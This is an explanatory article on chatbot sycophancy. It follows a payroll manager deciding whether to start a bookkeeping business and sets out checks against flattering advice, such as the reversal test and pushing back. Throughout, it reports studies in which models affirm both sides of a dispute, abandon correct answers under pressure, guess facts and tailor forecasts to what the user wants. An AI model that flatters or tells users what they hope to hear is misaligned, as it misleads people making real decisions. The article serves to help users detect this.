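Telling a chatbot to be tougher can make it withhold affirmation even where affirmation is appropriate. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) told models to be less validating in *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests of how far models protect a user's self-image, and the models stopped affirming users altogether. When told to be less validating only when appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to every request or to none.

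The manager can't look up the two rates for plans like hers. But she can ask in ways that make the chatbot less likely to approve an unsound plan, and she can test whether it would have approved almost anything.

### Reassuring signs that carry little weight

Some features of a chatbot's answer appear about as often when a plan is bad as when it is good, so they are weak evidence of whether the plan is good.

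Persuasive reasons don't show that a chatbot's agreement is warranted, because it can write equally persuasive cases for leaving a job and for staying. Experiments on personal disputes by Cheng and colleagues suggest that readers may also not notice when a response is slanted.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide unless someone has compared it with the model's accuracy on similar questions. GPT-5.2, for example, was badly overconfident when forecasting future events.

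A chatbot's assurance that it is being honest is no reason to trust its answer more, because it generates the assurance in the same way as the rest of the answer. Asking for honesty can also suggest which answer the user wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a user who promises not to report a chatbot, tells it that it can be honest, and asks whether it really experiences things. A sycophantic chatbot would hint that it does, as though sharing a secret, while a well-calibrated one would say that it doesn't know. Allan Brooks's repeated requests for a reality check failed in a similar way.

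A chatbot that lists five risks on request would probably list five for any plan, so its objections don't prove that its judgment is independent. Objections can also be persuasive when they are wrong. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models would abandon correct answers after reading model-written counterarguments. The most stable model abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and the least stable abandoned 97.3%.

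### Writing down a view first

The manager's household spends $4,500 a month. She plans to charge each restaurant $500 a month, so she needs nine clients to cover her household's spending, ignoring tax and business costs. Two restaurants have shown interest. Her savings of $45,000 would last ten months without any income.

Before opening the chat, she writes: "There is a 40% chance that the business will cover our spending within a year. I'll stay in my job if fewer than five restaurants have signed by June." The note lets her see later whether the conversation changed her mind and whether it gave her a good reason to. The Nvidia experiment could measure how much ChatGPT changed the executives' forecasts only because everyone had made one beforehand.

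TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, an advice article for business leaders, recommends recording an initial view and treating it as a hypothesis. This recommendation comes from a practitioner and isn't based on a test. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also stated their leaning before they chatted, but all of them did, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Writing down an opinion can also make a person more attached to it. The condition about five restaurants is therefore more useful than the 40%, because the manager can use it to decide when to give up the plan. She should keep the note out of the chat, because it would reveal the answer she hopes for.

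### Asking a question that names the alternatives

A user can make agreement less likely by asking a question instead of stating a belief. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements asserting or denying the claim with varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the questions and statements, and two of these models scored the responses for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

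Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose as the user expressed more certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced". Models were less sycophantic when they first turned the user's statement into a question and then answered it than when the researchers told them not to be sycophantic.

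The 24 points come from a statistical model of the scores, so they don't mean that 24% more of the answers agreed with the user. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. Since the questions had no clear answers, the study can't show whether asking a question gets more accurate advice.

A question can still push a chatbot toward agreeing if it reveals your preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, including which job offer to take, and told them to reply only yes or no. Saying "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was the better choice raised the share of yes answers by 24 percentage points on average, with an increase in 105 of the 106 models. Models also said yes more often when a claim ended in an unsure "maybe?" than when the same claim ended in "right?".

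The wording of the question affected the answer even when the user expressed no preference. Parikh asked about both options in turn, so a model that always picked one over the other would say yes half the time. When asked whether to "go with" an option, the models said yes 71% of the time, so they approved of both options in at least two fifths of cases. When the question named both options and asked whether one was better, they said yes only 31% of the time. The exact percentages don't apply to ordinary advice, because many of the decisions were matters of taste and the models couldn't say "it depends" in a one-word reply.

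The manager could therefore ask, "A person can stay in a payroll job, start a bookkeeping service in the evenings, or leave and run it full time. Which is most likely to cover $4,500 a month within a year, and what does the answer depend on?" She would add her savings, her price and the number of interested restaurants. She should avoid writing, "I've decided to go out on my own. Good idea?"

Even a neutral question can get a stock answer, such as "start in the evenings." A question can also assume its conclusion. If the manager asks how to find clients after she resigns, she may get good advice about finding clients but none about whether to resign.

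### Hiding whose plan it is

The manager can also avoid saying that the plan is hers, so that the chatbot has less information about which answer would please her. She might write: "Assess this plan. A payroll manager with $45,000 in savings wants to start a bookkeeping service for restaurants."

The evidence for restating a question in the third person is weaker. Dubois and colleagues found that changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only a little, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. In the ELEPHANT tests, rewriting a dispute in the third person lowered the rate at which GPT-4o sided with both parties from 40% to 35%, but made almost no difference to a large Llama model. Some models still addressed the user as "you", as if the user were involved in the dispute.

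These rewrites kept the user's opinion, so a message that leaves out both the opinion and who holds it may work better. The manager also needs to turn off stored memory, since earlier chats may have mentioned the business.

This check can backfire if the user leaves out personal facts that matter, such as a child's medical costs or a partner's income. It is also a bad idea when the question concerns their own safety or mental health, because a good response depends on knowing who is at risk.

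### The reversal test

The manager can check whether the chatbot would agree with either choice by presenting the opposite decision in a new chat. In one chat, she describes someone who plans to leave the payroll job and asks, "Is this the right decision?" In the other, she gives the same facts but says the person plans to drop the business idea and stay. If the chatbot approves both times, its approval doesn't help her choose.

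*ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues) tested whether chatbots side with whoever is telling the story. It used 1,591 personal conflicts from Reddit in which readers had decided the writer was not in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and 11 models judged both versions separately. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

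In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 1,000 of these conflicts. They used both the public apps and the developer interfaces, and started a new conversation for each conflict.

| Model | Sided with both people in the public app | Sided with both people in the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
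| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Most published tests use the developer interface, where results can differ from those in the chatbot itself. The direction of the difference varies by company, so a user can't correct the published results with a simple rule. A user who runs the reversal test at least tests the product they will rely on.

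Random variation explains little of the result. Klem and Peters asked each question three times in the apps, and in 91% of cases the three attempts agreed on whether a model sided with both people. Longer answers varied more, so the manager should repeat each version once or twice before drawing a conclusion.

The percentages may exaggerate inconsistency, because people tell stories in ways that favour themselves, and a fair judge who heard only one side each time might reasonably clear both people. The manager has less of this problem because both of her chats contain the same facts. But leaving and staying may both be reasonable choices for her, so she can also ask in each chat for the probability that the business would cover $4,500 a month within a year. If the answer is 70% in the chat about leaving and 30% in the chat about staying, the chatbot is fitting its forecast to the decision.

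TechTarget suggests asking a chatbot for the strongest case for the opposite conclusion, which may turn up arguments the user has missed. But a chatbot will usually write such a case on request, so getting one doesn't show that the opposite conclusion is right. This is why it matters that the user asks for a judgement.

A chatbot can also pass the reversal test by giving everyone the same cautious advice. To check for this, the manager can change the facts instead of the decision. In one chat the person has $5,000 in savings and no interested restaurants, and in another nine restaurants have signed contracts. If the advice is the same in both, it doesn't depend on the quality of the plan.

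### Asking for the strongest objection

The manager next asks: "What is the most likely reason this plan would fail? Name the figure or fact that your objection depends on."

A reply that new businesses often struggle with cash flow would fit any new business. A useful reply might point out that the manager needs nine clients, has two possible ones, and could run out of savings before she reaches nine if she adds one a month. She can check this objection by working out the numbers. If she has two clients in the first month and adds one each month, she would have nine in the eighth. Her shortfall over the first seven months would total $14,000, which her savings would cover. The objection is wrong at that rate, but checking it shows her that the plan depends on how quickly restaurants sign up.

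She can then change the fact and ask again. If she says nine restaurants have already signed, the chatbot should drop any objection about finding clients. If it repeats that objection, or replaces it with an equally serious one about something else, it is probably objecting because she asked it to.

Asking for opposing views seems to make models less likely to accept a user's assumptions. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, it less often accepted the framing of Reddit users who were in the wrong. The researchers point out that users may not want two opposing answers on a sensitive subject.

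Some related evidence comes from a mock lawsuit, in which listing the weaknesses in their own case helped students settle. The manager should therefore write her own list before she reads the chatbot's. A specific objection can still be mistaken, and a chatbot can't object to a problem she hasn't mentioned, such as a clause in her employment contract that bars her from working for the company's clients.

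### Pushing back without a reason

In the same chat, the manager can reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" She has given no new information, so a well-founded answer should normally stay the same.

Giving way to pushback usually makes an assistant's answers worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback made two small models switch to a wrong answer in about 42% of cases where they had first answered correctly, and to the correct answer in only about 13% of cases where they had first answered wrongly.

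Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models in about 760,000 short exchanges. Some answers change even without pushback, so they compared each reply with the one the model gave when simply asked to answer again. In one set of tests, the models judged whether a person in a short story had acted wrongly.

The models differed in whether an opposing opinion or mild doubt from the user swayed them more. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38 percentage points, while mild doubt raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate by 13 points and the doubt by 22. Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed in either case. These differences are a reason for the manager to try both, for example by adding in a separate chat, "I think the plan will work."

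A chatbot may change its answer for reasons other than sycophancy. The question may be a close one for the model, since the effect of pushback was roughly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts had been divided from the start. The chatbot may also have found a mistake. On arithmetic problems, doubt often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and when it did, it usually got the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any new work, and was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one when the user stated the opposite opinion. The manager should look for a new reason that she can check.

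A model that keeps its answer under pressure may also keep it when shown good evidence against it, so standing firm doesn't prove good judgement either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) tested how four small models responded to pressure and to evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers. When the user supplied a relevant reference note, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers.

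The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure, which often made them worse at accepting evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model became 33 points less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one after reading the evidence.

The manager can test for both faults with two messages. In the first, she pushes back without giving a reason. In the second, she writes, "Now suppose seven more restaurants have signed contracts at $500 a month." A good adviser would keep the objection about clients after the first message and withdraw it after the second.

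### Checking the deciding fact outside the chat

Suppose the chatbot tells the manager that small restaurants usually pay about $500 a month for bookkeeping. If they actually pay $300, her plan needs 15 clients instead of nine, and the earlier checks might not reveal the error.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests them on factual questions in fields such as business, law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it didn't answer correctly. In late 2026 the rate was 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

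In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The increase from 51% to 59% doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's models got worse, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

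These rates cover only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so a 50% guessing rate doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to 15 of the other 30 at a rate of 50%, and to about one at a rate of 4%. Even the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered only 79% of the questions correctly. The test measures only factual knowledge, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model gives good advice.

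The manager can ask the chatbot, "Which single fact would change your recommendation if it were wrong?" Then she should check that fact elsewhere, for example by asking local bookkeepers for quotes and restaurant owners what they pay now. Asking the chatbot to confirm the price doesn't verify it, and a link it supplies is useful only if she opens it and finds the figure there.

People can easily check the wrong thing. The manager might spend an afternoon confirming the chatbot's figures on restaurant closures, because those are easy to look up, and never ask a restaurant owner about the price.

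### Asking a person who can lose by being wrong

A chatbot isn't affected if the manager's business fails. Cheng and colleagues argue that friends who give advice are accountable in a way that chatbots are not. A friend may have to live with the consequences in a shared social circle, and so has a reason to consider everyone affected, not just take the user's side.

The manager's partner would share the loss if the savings ran out, so it makes sense for her to ask them, "If I earn nothing for six months, what would we have to give up, and would you accept that?" She can also ask each interested restaurant owner to pay a $200 deposit. An owner who has to pay has more reason to think about whether they want the service than one who only has to say "I'd definitely use you."

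People with something at stake may also have interests that differ from hers. Her boss may want to keep her, and a business coach may want to sell her a course. Her partner may worry more about losing the savings than about her spending years in a job she dislikes. TechTarget recommends that companies name someone to challenge a decision, and that this person have access to the evidence and enough standing to disagree without being punished. The manager could ask a former colleague who has run a small business, provided she shows them the figures and doesn't just describe the idea.

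### Which checks researchers have tried on people

Many of the tests measured how models' answers change, not whether people who use the checks make better decisions. The experiments with people usually tested something slightly different from the check itself.

| Check | Tested on | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down a view first | People | Everyone did it, so there was no comparison group |
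| Asking a question | Models | Whether the advice is more accurate |
| Hiding whose plan it is | Models | Whether it works better when the opinion is removed too |
| Reversal test | Models | What people do when they find that a chatbot agrees with both sides |
| Asking for the strongest objection | People and models | Whether reading a chatbot's list helps as much as writing one's own |
| Pushing back without a reason | Models | Whether the results apply to open-ended plans |
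| Checking the deciding fact | People | The medical trial compared chatbots with ordinary sources, not with chatbots whose answers people had checked |
| Asking a person | People | The executives who discussed Nvidia's share price had little to lose, and the result covers one share over one month |

### Adding up the results

The manager would be wrong to treat each check her plan passes as separate evidence, because the answers are likely to share the same mistakes, as with the strategy advice that several models agreed on.

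Asking repeatedly until the chatbot approves is even worse. If it approves of an unsound plan 30% of the time and its answers vary at random, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five fresh chats will approve. The manager should decide beforehand how many times to ask, and count all the answers.

Suppose the chatbot approves of both leaving and staying in the reversal test, so she ignores its verdict. It bases its objection about the number of clients on her figures and maintains it when she pushes back, so she looks into it. She learns that nearby restaurants pay about $300 a month, not $500, and only one of the two interested owners pays the deposit. By June she has one client and would need 15. She wrote in her note that she would stay if fewer than five had signed, so she keeps her job and does that restaurant's books in the evenings.
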